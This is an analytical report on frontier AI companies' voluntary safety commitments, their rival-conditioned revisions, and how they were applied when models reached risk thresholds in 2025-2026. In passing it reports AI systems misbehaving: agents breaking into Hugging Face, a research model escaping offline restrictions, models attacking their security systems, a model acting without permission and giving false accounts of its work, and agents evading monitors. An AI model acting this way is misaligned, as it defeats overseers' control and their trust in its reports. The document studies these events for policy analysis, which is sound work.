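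OpenAI could argue that this clause is consistent with the Seoul text, which lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk. The promise to stop also still applies as long as no rival does worse. But the clause narrows the promise, because OpenAI can now set aside a safeguard it had thought necessary if another company is careless.

The fourth condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards more protective than those of the rival it cites, which prevents a downward spiral in which each company undercuts the last. This requirement may be weak, because if the rival has no safeguards, even basic refusal training would meet it.

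OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are good enough. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce that a rival's behaviour affected this decision.

The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both this change and the clause on rivals. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need solutions across society and that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. These may be sensible decisions about where to spend effort, but the stop clause can't apply in those areas because OpenAI has set no thresholds for them.

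### Conditions tied to rivals at Google DeepMind and Meta

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and wrote that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it includes no procedure for confirming what others have done. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and chemical weapons is firmer. As METR quoted it in December 2025, it compares a model's effects with a world without generative AI, so a rival's release doesn't change the baseline.

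Before Meta revised its framework in 2026, how much its critical threshold restrained it depended on what other developers had released. In the version METR quoted, a model reached the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had defined. Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate such a model. But once a rival released a model that enabled the same scenario, Meta's model would no longer be unique, so the threshold could stop applying without Meta editing the framework or announcing a change.

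### Anthropic's old pledge and its replacement

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, contained the best-known promise to pause training. PC Gamer quotes its statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. Version 2.2 was more specific about what would happen if a model needed the stronger ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards and the company couldn't implement them at once. Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the required protection against theft was in place.

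A footnote to that pledge already allowed an exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI's clause from the previous month, the footnote didn't require Anthropic to stay more protective than the other developer.

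Version 3.0 made the earlier exception the general rule. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding standard, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, is among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment to meet a higher standard in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

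| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can make the strong argument, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can argue that their risks are contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
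| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

None of these covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. In that situation, the company may go ahead even if it judges the risk from the industry's models, including its own, to be high. If its case for going ahead rests largely on how little risk its own models add, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must both approve the report that makes the case. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant.

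The change contradicts the Seoul stop clause in that situation, because the clause has no exception for a company whose rivals are worse. Anthropic did publish the change with reasons, as the Seoul text requires. It could also argue that its threshold is now the point at which risks outweigh benefits, but that would stretch the word "threshold" a long way. The signatories promised limits that somebody could check, and Anthropic would be weighing risks against benefits case by case.

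A company can contradict a promise on paper without having broken it. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It also made some promises that don't depend on rivals, such as keeping protections at least as strong as its existing ones for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. But it no longer promises to stop if those protections prove inadequate.

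The new policy also reversed the effect of uncertainty. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Under version 3.0, its promises to delay take effect only if there is clear or strong evidence about competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in those cases it is free to continue.

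### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July. Version 3.1 added that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic described this as a clarification. That seems fair, because no policy had ever prevented it from pausing. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

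The later edits to thresholds matter more. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. To reach it, a model previously had to give significant help towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as damaging as COVID-19. Requiring more expertise makes the threshold harder to reach, while requiring less damage makes it easier, so the net effect isn't clear.

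Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in versions 3.1 and 3.4 of its policy. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also crosses it if overall AI progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years' progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

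In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they greatly sped up research while other sources of progress dried up, because the overall pace would probably stay the same instead of increasing. The same definition determines which models count as "highly capable", and therefore when the promises to delay can apply.

OpenAI announced a more thorough rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI planned to strengthen monitoring, introduce safeguards earlier in development and tighten them as it scaled up the later stages of training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after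 the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

These changes go in the opposite direction to the clause on rivals. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that teams could not proceed until training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model has to pass at each stage before moving to the next. Both rules fit the stop clause well, and they cover development as well as release.

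The timing was less reassuring, because OpenAI was revising its rules for the most dangerous models when it first needed them. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 1 September 2026, two weeks after reports of the rewrite, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a new model, Astra, as Critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework it had applied. This breaks no promise, since OpenAI had stated only an expectation.

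OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a document for legal compliance, separate from their voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company will "continue to use and evolve" its voluntary framework. Editing the voluntary framework therefore doesn't change what the law requires.

### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. If a careful company pauses and a careless one doesn't, it says, the careless company sets the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had voiced similar concerns. Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. OpenAI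 has since made a related case for shared rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

The argument against pausing is strongest when a pause would achieve little. If a rival is a month behind and does not intend to stop, a pause gives the world only one more month. The argument is weaker when the leading company is well ahead, and Anthropic accepts this by promising to delay in that case.

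Critics mostly object that the change devalues such promises. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else would make such a pledge if Anthropic couldn't keep its own. Competition was also predictable. Keeping a promise to stop was always going to hurt a company most when rivals were close, which is also when the promise was most needed.

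Another problem is that every company can use the same reasoning at once, each citing the others. Mowshowitz also argues that Anthropic's participation encourages others to race, and that a company could set a good example from second place. On this view, Anthropic is partly responsible for the pressure it gives as its reason for not stopping.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since promised in an essay to stop if the company could no longer build AI safely, while calling a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The promise sets no threshold, and Mowshowitz replied that Amodei hadn't explained how he would know when the company had reached that point. As Mowshowitz describes it, the promise doesn't depend on what rivals do. By contrast, Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay only in two scenarios defined by what competitors are doing. In other cases, under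 the policy, Anthropic would only strongly consider pausing.

### A payoff table for two companies

A simple game with invented numbers shows how the incentive to race works and what could offset it. In each round, companies C and D separately decide whether to hold back or race. Each cell gives C's payoff, then D's.

| | D holds back | D races |
|---|---|---|
| C holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| C races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

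If D holds back, C gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If D races, C gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So whatever D does, C gains a point by racing, and the same is true for D. Both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if the companies play repeatedly and each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that races first gets 4 points instead of 3 in that round, but once its rival responds, it gets 1 instead of 3 in each later round. If it expects nine more rounds on average, it can expect to gain 1 point and lose 18.

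This works only if each rival notices when the other races. If C can race in secret, D keeps holding back and C gets 4 points a round indefinitely. D has the same temptation, so both end up racing and get 1 point a round each, instead of the 3 they would have gotten by following the rule.

The rival doesn't need perfect information, however. If *n* is the average number of rounds still to come and *p* is the chance that the rival notices a round of racing, the expected loss from racing is 2 × *n* × *p*. Holding back is worthwhile as long as this loss is at least 1.

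- With nine rounds to come, a 1 in 18 chance of being caught is enough.
- With one round to come, the chance has to be at least 1 in 2.
- With an average of less than half a round to come, even certain detection doesn't help.
- With no chance of detection, holding back never pays, however long the game lasts.

The third case may be the most relevant to frontier AI. A company that believes the next model will decide who wins, for example through recursive self-improvement, has little reason to fear what its rivals do afterwards, so it would need some other reason to hold back.

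The frameworks also start from different positions in this game. OpenAI's clause keeps its requirements in place until it has confirmed that a rival is doing worse. Two companies with that rule would begin at 3 each, although a rival that raced in secret could exploit either of them. Anthropic's second scenario commits it to matching competitors' safeguards only after it has strong evidence that they are careful. Two companies that each waited for such evidence before holding back at all would begin at 1 each and might stay there, even if both wanted to stop racing.

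The rule is harder to sustain with more companies, because one that never signed anything can trigger the response. A company can also trigger it by mistaking a rival's ordinary progress for racing. Anthropic's policy depends on competitors giving "legible demonstrations" of their safety work, and outside audits could make those demonstrations easier to believe.

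## What companies did when models reached the thresholds

Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each concluded that a model had reached one of their thresholds, or that they couldn't rule this out. They released the models in the table with stronger safeguards or restricted access. In the latest case, OpenAI slowed the model's development before releasing it.

| Model | Finding | Action | Delay |
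|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Might have reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Release with ASL-3 safeguards | None announced |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Release with stronger safeguards | None announced |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | High in cybersecurity, as a precaution | Release with cyber safeguards | None announced |
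| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Very strong cyber abilities | Access for selected organisations only | About two months until a safer version came out |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Critical in cybersecurity | Slower development, then release with the strongest cyber functions withheld | About four weeks from first warning to release |

### Releases with stronger safeguards

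Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released without being able to rule out that it could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but its policy at the time required the stronger safeguards because the possibility couldn't be ruled out, and they were ready at launch. The main drawbacks were probably the cost of building and running the safeguards and the refusal of some legitimate requests.

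OpenAI took a similar course in biology. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its framework, that decision meant the model needed adequate safeguards before release.

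GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards that the company's framework required at that level against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developers intend. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to cover only models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked.

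Outsiders could hardly check that reply. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy among the abilities for which the company was still developing threat models and advanced tests. So whether the safeguards were compulsory depended on an ability for which OpenAI had set no threshold.

Anthropic went further than the earlier measures by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from most customers. It released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), and one of its product managers called that release "deliberately more conservative". Anthropic's framework doesn't seem to have required it to restrict the Preview. The company chose not to set a cyber threshold in the 2025 version, and the 2026 version's promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

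A company loses revenue when it restricts a model that customers would have paid to use. Dario Amodei has written that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who quotes the claim, agrees only in part. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

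### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. For models at this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans".

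OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on the model unless the work met stricter security requirements, and started monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also voluntarily told the Trump administration that it planned to delay the release. Axios suggested this could be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing progress on one of its models because of cyber concerns.

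Over the next three weeks, the evidence grew stronger. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a private test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

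On 1 September OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical and wrote in the same post that its safeguards already reduced the risk enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave the strongest cyber functions only to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. The framework therefore had its effect before the formal rating, when OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical. Acting on suspicion was more cautious than waiting for proof, but it also meant that the public never saw OpenAI hold back a model that it had definitely rated Critical.

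OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. In another OpenAI test, of what the models do when they can't solve their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

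The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found in simulations that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This doesn't contradict the earlier, more reassuring result, because the tests put the models in different situations. But it weakens OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date", and it became public only after the release.

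Astra had no announced release date, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how long the safeguards delayed it.

### The pauses of August 2026

OpenAI's restrictions on Astra overlapped with a wider slowdown after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Much of the slowdown concerned reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

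| What OpenAI stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July incident | Gradually, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Between the incident and 18 August | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
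| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | 7 August | As each activity met the requirements |
| Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |

During OpenAI's August pause, smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest run remained on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 1 September, after the largest run had restarted, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

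It isn't clear how much of this the framework required. Fortune linked the pause to the framework's rules for Critical models, but OpenAI did not give exact dates for the two weeks, which may have begun before it suspected that Astra was Critical. The pause also covered other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and said the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The framework probably required the measures for Astra but not all the others.

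OpenAI had already paused access to a model for reasons unrelated to a threshold. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how staff had been trying out the model, which was trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access because the model failed in new ways that the usual pre-release tests had missed.

The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was a monitoring overhead of about 20 per cent, which varies widely between tasks.

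Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in the same week, said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic delayed training of its own in November. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a difference of a few weeks in release dates could matter to investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as OpenAI keeping its own promise, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety work.

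### The September pause and how it ended

The second pause began after another containment failure. On 20 September a research model in training got past the restrictions that kept it offline and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

The monitoring worked, but staff seem to have responded slowly by the company's own standard. A month earlier, the company had written that staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert was top priority, the run continued for about two hours too long.

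OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, a rival that wanted to match the pause would apparently have had no public way of knowing it was over.

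OpenAI set the terms of the restart itself:

- Frontier models train without access to the live internet. They practise on stored copies of web pages, which OpenAI calls an offline world.
- Teams of OpenAI's own agents keep trying to break out of the training environment, and the company has reserved substantial computing power for this.
- The results of those attempts count towards the safety case, a structured argument that a training run is safe enough to proceed.

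In break-out attempts before OpenAI resumed training, agents found serious flaws in almost every service that still gave them limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported that the agents had found no route to the internet that was easy to use while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't mean that no route existed.

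The ban on internet access has no end date. OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company didn't explain what those improvements would be. The ban is stricter than a two-week pause in that it applies to every future frontier run, but OpenAI can lift it whenever it judges the safeguards good enough.

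In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two organisations said they had not verified the fixes.

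The framework's role in this pause is less clear than in August. No new threshold finding triggered the pause, and the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing for release. If the research model was Critical, the framework required adequate safeguards during its development, and the incident was evidence that the existing safeguards were inadequate. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for a broader rule, that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

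### The model that OpenAI did not release

According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Of these cases, this is the closest to the promise "not to ... deploy" in the Seoul text, but the reason had little to do with how dangerous the model's abilities were.

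In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks, but that persistence also made it more likely to overstep its instructions. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quoted her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to the user.

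The framework may still have required the decision. OpenAI rated the previous and next versions of Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so this one probably was too. A company that releases such a model has to show that it can prevent unauthorised actions, which is difficult if the model tends to exceed its authority. But Jain spoke of OpenAI's high bar for models it releases to users and did not say a threshold had forced the decision.

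OpenAI released GPT-6.1's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. GPT-6.1 had been planned for October, so the delay was between 17 and 47 days. By scrapping it, OpenAI lost a few weeks of sales from an improved model, while the earlier Astra remained available.

The new release also crossed the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI had released to the public with that rating. OpenAI responded to the ratings by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters. It announced the rating and released the model together, as it had with the High ratings of 2025 and early 2026.

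### Whether a joint promise had any effect

A joint promise might have caused a company's restraint if the company's own framework didn't require it, if the company cited the joint text as its reason, or if the company would have gone ahead without the promise. The table covers the first and third of these conditions. Its last column is a judgement, since nobody can observe what a company would have done without the agreement.

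| Action | Did the company's framework require it? | Would the company probably have acted without a joint promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Yes | Yes, under a policy older than the Seoul text |
| OpenAI's safeguards for its first High models | Yes, once it treated them as High, though the extent was disputed for cyber | Yes, for the same reason |
| Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview | Apparently not | Yes, because the Seoul clause applies only to thresholds a company has set |
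| Safeguards and limited access for GPT-6 Astra | Yes for adequate safeguards, but OpenAI chose the form | Yes, under its own framework |
| August pauses | Partly | Probably, after the Hugging Face incident |
| September pause | Possibly | Probably, after a second containment failure |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly | Probably, because customers need a model that follows instructions |

No signatory is confirmed to have said that it was invoking the Seoul clause. The most likely places for such a statement were OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, where it explained why it was slowing down and on what terms it would release Astra. All three cite OpenAI's own framework, and none mentions Seoul or any other joint commitment. A company might have cited the clause elsewhere, for instance in private talks with a government, but that would have done little to show the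 public that the promise was working.

The joint agreements may have had an earlier, indirect effect by encouraging companies to write the frameworks they later followed. OpenAI's history gives this some support. In an October 2023 progress report on the White House commitments, OpenAI announced that it was developing a policy for catastrophic risks, and it published its framework two months later. In its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), OpenAI counted the framework as progress on the promises made at Seoul and at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England.

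OpenAI's framework was five months old when the company signed the Seoul text, so that text can't explain why the framework exists. The White House commitments came before the framework, but they contained no limit on capabilities. OpenAI also already had a way to hold back models. A Deployment Safety Board that it shared with Microsoft had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of capability. The first model to come before the board was GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months before it signed the White House commitments.

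Anthropic also published its first policy before the Seoul summit. The commitments made there could have changed more at companies that did not yet have a framework, but none of the cases above involves such a company.

Other pressures would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction. Since July it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Legal requirements may also have been a cause, although OpenAI says its framework goes beyond them in some situations.

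OpenAI's account of the September pause is further evidence that the joint promises had little effect. OpenAI wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Its main American rivals had all signed the Seoul commitments, which were supposed to let each company know where the others would stop.

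## Safety testing before release and government access to models

A company can apply the stop clause only if it learns what a model can do before releasing it. The 2023 and 2024 agreements therefore include promises to test. A company that says it tested a model may mean only that its own staff ran some tests. Saying that outsiders ran them is a stronger claim, and saying that a bad result could have delayed the release is stronger still.

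### What the companies promised

The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 promised to have their models red-teamed by their own staff and by independent experts, but not to let any government test them.

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, several governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The British government called this a landmark agreement, but published it as a statement by the summit's chair, which the companies did not sign. The statement set no deadline and didn't require any company to hand over a particular model.

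The Seoul text required a risk assessment before every deployment but left outside evaluation to each company's judgement.

| Text | Who tests | Can a bad result stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Company staff and independent experts | No rule |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Governments as well as companies | No rule |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Yes, if the company judges that the risk stays above its own threshold |

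### How a pre-release test works

Before an outside test begins, the company and the tester have to settle five matters.

| Matter | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Access | Whether testers see the model with its safeguards, without them, or both |
| Version | Whether they test the model that customers will use |
| Time | How many attacks and tasks they can try |
| Publication | Whether anyone else learns the results, and when |
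| Consequence | Whether the company has to fix a problem before release |

Testers need access to a model without safeguards to see what it can do, and with safeguards to see how well they hold. The stop clause depends on both kinds of test because it concerns the risk left after safeguards. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that the main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), often receives models with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from across government can join its tests.

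The version tested matters because companies often keep working on a model until shortly before launch. If they train it further or change its filters after the test, the results are for a different version from the one customers use.

Testers need enough time with a model before release because some dangerous behaviour is rare, and attackers can keep trying for months afterwards. Suppose a model produces a working attack once in every 100 attempts on average. Testers who can make 50 attempts have about a 40 per cent chance of seeing one (1 − 0.99^50). With 300 attempts, the chance rises to about 95 per cent.

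### The disputes of 2024

Even the companies' own tests were uneven in the first year. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, an ability named in the White House text. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. A whistleblower said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI did test the model, but tests done this way were unlikely to change the launch date.

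The argument about government access began in April 2024, when Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not let the UK AI Safety Institute test their forthcoming models. Anthropic had released its latest models in March without such a test. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. Meta's Nick Clegg objected that companies could not satisfy a separate tester in every country.

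This was not clearly a broken promise. The companies had accepted a role for governments in general, but none had signed a promise to give this institute every new model. The British government still had grounds to expect access, because it had presented Bletchley as an agreement to test models before release. Clegg's objection had some merit, since a model might face a dozen national tests with different methods. The companies could have addressed it by agreeing on one or two institutes whose results the other institutes would accept.

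### Agreements with the US and UK institutes

Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

The American and British institutes then jointly tested two models before release, though neither institute had the power to delay them. They found that publicly known tricks got round the safeguards of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most cases. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of cybersecurity challenges, while the best earlier model they compared it with solved 35 per cent. The institutes published their results only after the public could use the models, four weeks after release for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after for o1.

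In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with CAISI, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. That count doesn't show how often the centre found something serious or whether a company changed a model in response. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but the five companies it named did not include Meta, which had signed the White House commitments and the Seoul text.

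In December 2026 the UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved its hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), staff had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help.

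The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the usual safeguards against attacks, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with either model. The institute nevertheless called its findings a floor on the models' abilities, because it had seen them do original security research that it had not observed before. It published the findings almost three months after OpenAI began releasing Astra and two weeks after GPT-6.2 was released. It isn't clear whether the institute ran this test before either release.

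Testing bodies also have limited capacity, and their own safety problems can reduce it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents in a test took action against real people. The pause was in force on 3 September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, and the institute resumed most testing at the end of the month.

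### The American review scheme of June 2026

American developers had to share safety test results with the federal government until the Trump administration cancelled the requirement, as AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* recounts. The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities.

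President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary review of new AI models on 2 June. The White House had cancelled a signing planned for May over fears that the order would hold back innovation. According to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for a review, and the final order allowed up to 30.

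The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a review in four steps.

1. Government agencies design a classified test of a model's cyber abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A company that chooses to take part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
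4. The company and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, for instance to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order allows the government up to 30 days of access, ending when the company plans to give the model to trusted partners. News reports generally describe the period as ending at public release. If a company gave partners a model on 1 September and released it to the public on 1 October, the government could have had access from 2 August, 60 days before the public. But "up to" sets no minimum, so a company could also take part by allowing a single day of access.

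The scheme covers only models with advanced cyber abilities, so it leaves out the biological risks named in the 2023 commitments. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June it restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from either developer (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

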